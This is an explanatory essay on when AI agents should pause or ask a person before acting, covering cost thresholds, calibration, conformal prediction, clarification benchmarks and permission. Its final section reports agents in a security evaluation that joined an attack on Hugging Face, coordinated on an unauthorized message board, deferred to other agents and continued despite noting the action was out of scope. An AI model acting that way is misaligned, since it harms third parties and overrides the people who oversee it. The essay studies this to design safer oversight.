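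For some actions, the threshold is too high to be useful. If a mistake would do 1,000 times as much harm as a pause, the agent should go ahead only when its confidence is above 0.999. To establish with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below one in 1,000, an operator would need about 3,000 similar steps without an error. Few operators have such a record, so it makes more sense for the agent to pause before every such action, however confident it is. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes a setting like this, where the assistant gathers information and writes drafts freely but always stops before an action that affects anyone outside.

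The operator can also reduce the loss. If the agent moves the folder to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting it, and $L$ falls from 10 to 2, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

### What overconfidence does to the rule

In the forecasting study, predictions with a stated probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time. Suppose the server agent is equally overconfident. At a stated 0.93, the rule gives an expected loss of $0.07 \times 10 = 0.7$, less than the loss of 1 from pausing, so the agent goes ahead. The true expected loss is $0.30 \times 10 = 3$, three times the loss from pausing.

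DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also show that a constant bias moves the effective threshold by the size of the bias. If an agent always overstates its chance of being right by 0.23, a threshold of 0.90 will make it pause only when its true chance is below 0.67. An operator with a record of outcomes can correct for this.

No such correction helps when the agent gives every step the same high rating. Suppose it rates each of 100 steps 0.95 and gets 20 wrong. With a threshold of 0.9 it never pauses and the total loss is 200, while with a threshold of 0.96 it pauses at every step and the total loss is 100. Recalibrating the ratings to 0.80 also leads to pausing at every step, but the operator could have worked out from the error rate alone that this gives the lower loss.

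### Three triggers on the same hundred steps

In this invented example, an agent takes 100 steps, 20 of them wrong. Stated doubt flags 6 of the wrong steps and 5 of the right ones. An internal signal, such as a probe, flags 12 wrong and 15 right. A trigger that fires on either signal flags 14 wrong and 18 right. Each pause adds 1 to the penalty, and the operator catches every wrong step at which the agent pauses. The total penalty is the number of pauses plus $L$ for each wrong step the trigger misses.

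| Trigger | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps flagged | Total cost, L = 2 | Total cost, L = 10 | Total cost, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 0 | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| Stated doubt | 6 | 5 | 39 | 151 | 291 |
| Internal signal | 12 | 15 | 43 | 107 | 187 |
| Either one | 14 | 18 | 44 | 92 | 152 |
| Always pause | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At $L = 10$, the combined trigger has the lowest total loss. Pausing at every step gives a loss of 100, which is lower than using either signal alone. A trigger improves on constant pausing only if fewer than 10% of the steps it leaves unflagged are wrong. Stated doubt leaves 89 steps unflagged, and 14 of them (16%) are wrong. The internal signal leaves 73, and 8 of them (11%) are wrong. Only the combined trigger gets below 10%, with 6 wrong out of 68.

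The ranking changes with the loss. When the loss is below about 2.6, stated doubt ranks above the other two triggers because it interrupts least. Below about 1.8, never pausing ranks first. Above about 11.3, pausing at every step ranks first.

Whether combining the two signals helps also depends on how much they overlap. In this example, stated doubt catches two wrong steps that the internal signal missed, but it also causes three needless stops. If it had caught only wrong steps that the internal signal had already flagged, the combined trigger would cost 110, slightly more than the internal signal alone. Ji and colleagues found that adding stated doubt to semantic entropy helped on single trivia questions, though sometimes very little. For agents, the overlap is still unknown.

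A shortage of reviewers could also favor stated doubt. If the operator has time to review 11 of every hundred steps, reviewing the steps with stated doubt catches 6 errors, while 11 steps picked at random from the internal signal's 27 flags would contain about 5. A stricter threshold on the internal signal might do better than a random pick if flagged steps with a stronger signal are more likely to be wrong.

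### The thresholds that models already have

An agent that can choose between acting and asking has a threshold for asking, even if nobody set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models, using records of human decisions such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind, for example 91%. The model made a prediction, then either implemented it or escalated the case to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

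The estimated thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B to over 90% for four other models. For two of those four, the fitted value was above 100%, so they would apparently escalate most cases even if the predictions were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, was at 91%. The prompts didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced one model with another could unintentionally make the agent pause much more or less often.

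The researchers then told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for acting. The table shows how often each model made the better choice under that weighting.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
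| Costs given and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation raised its score to 100%, including on a type of decision it had not trained on. However, the training taught the model to do arithmetic with an accuracy figure supplied in the prompt. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Software outside the model can do this arithmetic without any training, so the hard part is getting a trustworthy value of $p$.

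### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction can set a threshold without a calibrated $p$. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should stop and ask a person. A language model listed four possible next actions, and the software added a fifth option for "not listed here". Each option's score came from the model's next-token probabilities.

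To set the threshold, the researchers collected 400 example situations and labeled the right action in each. For each example, they computed 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, which is large when the model favored wrong actions. They sorted these values from smallest to largest and picked one near the end. To be right at least 85% of the time, the basic method picks the 341st value, because $401 \times 0.85$ rounds up to 341. Suppose that value is 0.80. In a new situation, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$. The robot acts if exactly one option is left and asks for help otherwise.

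If the probabilities for the server agent's three possible folders were 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, two options would remain and the agent would ask. With probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only one would remain and it would go ahead.

The kept options include the right one at least 85% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Poor probabilities lead to more questions instead of more failures. With GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards certain option letters, the method still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model, Google's PaLM 2.

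In the kitchen tests with PaLM 2, the plan was right 87% of the time, compared with 62% without any help. A simpler method that added up the uncalibrated probabilities needed help in 81% of cases to do as well. The simulations also tested a stated-doubt trigger, in which the model labeled itself "certain" or "uncertain". This did well at some success rates, but the user couldn't choose the rate, and the results were further from the target.

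The guarantee covers all cases together, including those in which a person supplied the answer, so the robot could be right less than 85% of the time when it acts alone. In the kitchen tests, it acted alone in 33% of cases, and 13% of all plans failed. If every failure had occurred when it acted alone, it would have been wrong in about 39% of those cases. An operator applying the pause rule needs the error rate for steps where the robot doesn't pause, which the conformal guarantee doesn't provide.

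The guarantee also requires that new situations resemble the 400 examples, that people answer correctly, and that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately. An out-of-date file listing would violate the last condition. For multistep tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. With a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of its tasks, but it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the tasks. Labeling the 400 multistep examples took about four hours.

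Later systems have used other triggers. *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) uses a form of stated doubt. A robot's language model writes a special marker when an instruction is ambiguous, and the software, rather than the model, then suspends the robot's movement until the user replies. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) uses an internal signal. It averages the token log-probabilities of each allowed action, turns these averages into probabilities with a softmax, and calls a second model as a critic when the choice is ambiguous. The method needs a list of allowed actions, which exists in a simulated household but not on a server where the agent can write any command.

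### Success, intent and permission

So far, $p$ has been the chance that a step is "right", but a step can be wrong in different ways. The server agent may doubt whether its command will work, which folder the user meant by "the old backups", or whether it is allowed to delete anything on a drive that another team also uses. It can test the command, but only the user can say which folder they meant, and only someone with authority over the drive can give permission. A single confidence rating can't show whether the agent should run a test, ask the user, or seek permission.

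*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates doubt about success from doubt about the request. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the action and, separately, how much the request left open, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If the second number was 0.5 or more, the agent had to ask for clarification. Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in a simulated online shop and in the ALFWorld household, after removing details from half the tasks. For example, a request for a black leather item might omit both adjectives.

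The measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. The table gives averages over the five models. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical agent that asks about every task.

| Method | F1, shopping | F1, household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence rating per step | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One rating, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
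| Separate ratings for action and request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separate ratings did much better than a single one, but by this measure they did worse in the shop than asking every time, and about the same in the household. Accuracy, which also gives credit for not asking needlessly, averaged 49% in the shop and 68% in the household, where asking every time would get about 50%. Results varied widely by model. When a request in the shop was incomplete, GLM-4.7 asked 83% of the time and GPT-5.1 asked 11% of the time.

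Some of the improvement may come from the instructions rather than the separation. The prompt for the new method told the agent to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option, while the other prompts only told it to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The extra ratings may also have distracted the agents. Average task success across all benchmarks fell from 28.6% with one rating to 27.0% with two, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

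No threshold suited every model. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household tasks, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 0.64 to 0.07 for GPT-5.1.

*Knowing When to Ask*, also from June 2026, uses no separate threshold. The agent rates asking a question on the same scale as each possible next action and compares them directly. It may ask because no action looks workable, or because it has a favorite but still has doubts. The researchers tested nine models on assigning goods to customs codes in a tree of 30,000 nodes. As the models shifted from asking when stuck to asking despite having a favorite, the share of questions followed by a correct next step rose from 50% to 74%. These figures exclude steps where the agent should have asked but didn't. The shared scale also leaves the operator no way to adjust for more serious mistakes unless the agent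 considers their consequences in its ratings.

Other methods match each doubt to a source that can resolve it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) has an agent either ask the user or check with its tools, and forbids asking the user about anything the tools can look up. Training can also help. An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether a question was needed for 84% of all instructions, vague and complete combined.

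Without such measures, agents tend to guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which agents picked the right item on a website after an ambiguous request. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two readings of the request still pointed to different items. This is a problem for internal signals as well as stated doubt. A probe trained on whether runs succeeded would have learned from those 69 runs to associate guessing what the user wants with success.

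### Closed models and thresholds that go out of date

Asking for ratings and repeated sampling both need only text, so both can be used with agents built on closed models, which don't reveal their hidden states or full token probabilities. An operator could reserve repeated sampling for the few commands that can do serious damage, so Matsnev goes too far in concluding that asking for ratings is the only practical method for these agents.

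Whatever the signal, the operator has to recalibrate the threshold when the model, the prompt or the kind of task changes. This takes graded runs, and in Shaikh's analysis the bound on the excess cost of a learned trigger shrinks with the inverse square root of their number, so halving the bound takes four times as many runs. Shaikh also concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule, and that the main obstacle is cases in which the agent is confidently wrong. A first test let a small coding model hand over to a larger one. At the same cost, handing over partway through did better than deciding after the small model had finished.

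Pausing also distorts the record that the operator needs for recalibration. A person checks whether a step was right when the agent pauses, but an error in an unpaused step may go unnoticed for months, as with a faulty backup that nobody needs until the main copy fails. Unpaused steps will then look safer in the record than they are. Checking a random sample of them would correct this and require only a few extra reviews.

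### Permission and the pressure to finish

An action can exceed an agent's authority even if it does no harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) therefore measures whether agents exceed their authorization separately from whether they cause damage. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a test for single actions. The agent may act if what it has seen settles everything the request presupposes, if the user has resolved the open points, or if it tells the user about them while the action can still be reversed. The paper cites a principle of American agency law, under which someone who should realize that an instruction has conflicting readings ordinarily has no authority to act on it. By this test, the server agent could move an ambiguous folder to a holding area and tell the user, but it couldn't delete the folder and tell the user afterwards.

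The probes described so far predict correct answers, successful runs or disagreement among samples. None of the studies tested whether a probe detects doubt about permission, and accuracy at predicting those other outcomes is no evidence that it does. A command that deletes another team's files may run perfectly, so a probe trained to predict successful runs should give it a high score. A permission probe would need training examples labeled by whether the agent had authority to act, and a test on kinds of authority that were not in its training data.

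Agents can write that an action exceeds their permission and still take it. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at OpenAI, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part and a few held back from particular actions, but these concerns rarely made a material difference. METR searched all the transcripts it had and found that three to six agents had considered alerting a human but none had done so.

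METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and its report doesn't include a count of the agents that voiced such concerns. METR also studied only agents that had used an unauthorized message board to coordinate. Any agent whose doubts had kept it away from the board would be missing from the sample, so the report can't show how often doubt about permission makes an agent stop.

It does show why a confidence threshold would be the wrong trigger here. Many of these agents stated outright that the attack was out of scope, and they could still have rated each next command as likely to work. Software that searched the reasoning for statements about scope or authorization could have found them in the traces where agents wrote them down.

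The pressure to finish the task seems to have outweighed the agents' concerns. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board, but treated the other agents there as the authority. If the server agent writes that it might not be allowed to touch a shared drive, the software that runs its commands should therefore hold the deletion until a person with authority over the drive has answered. The agent should not be the one to decide whether its doubt is serious enough to pause.
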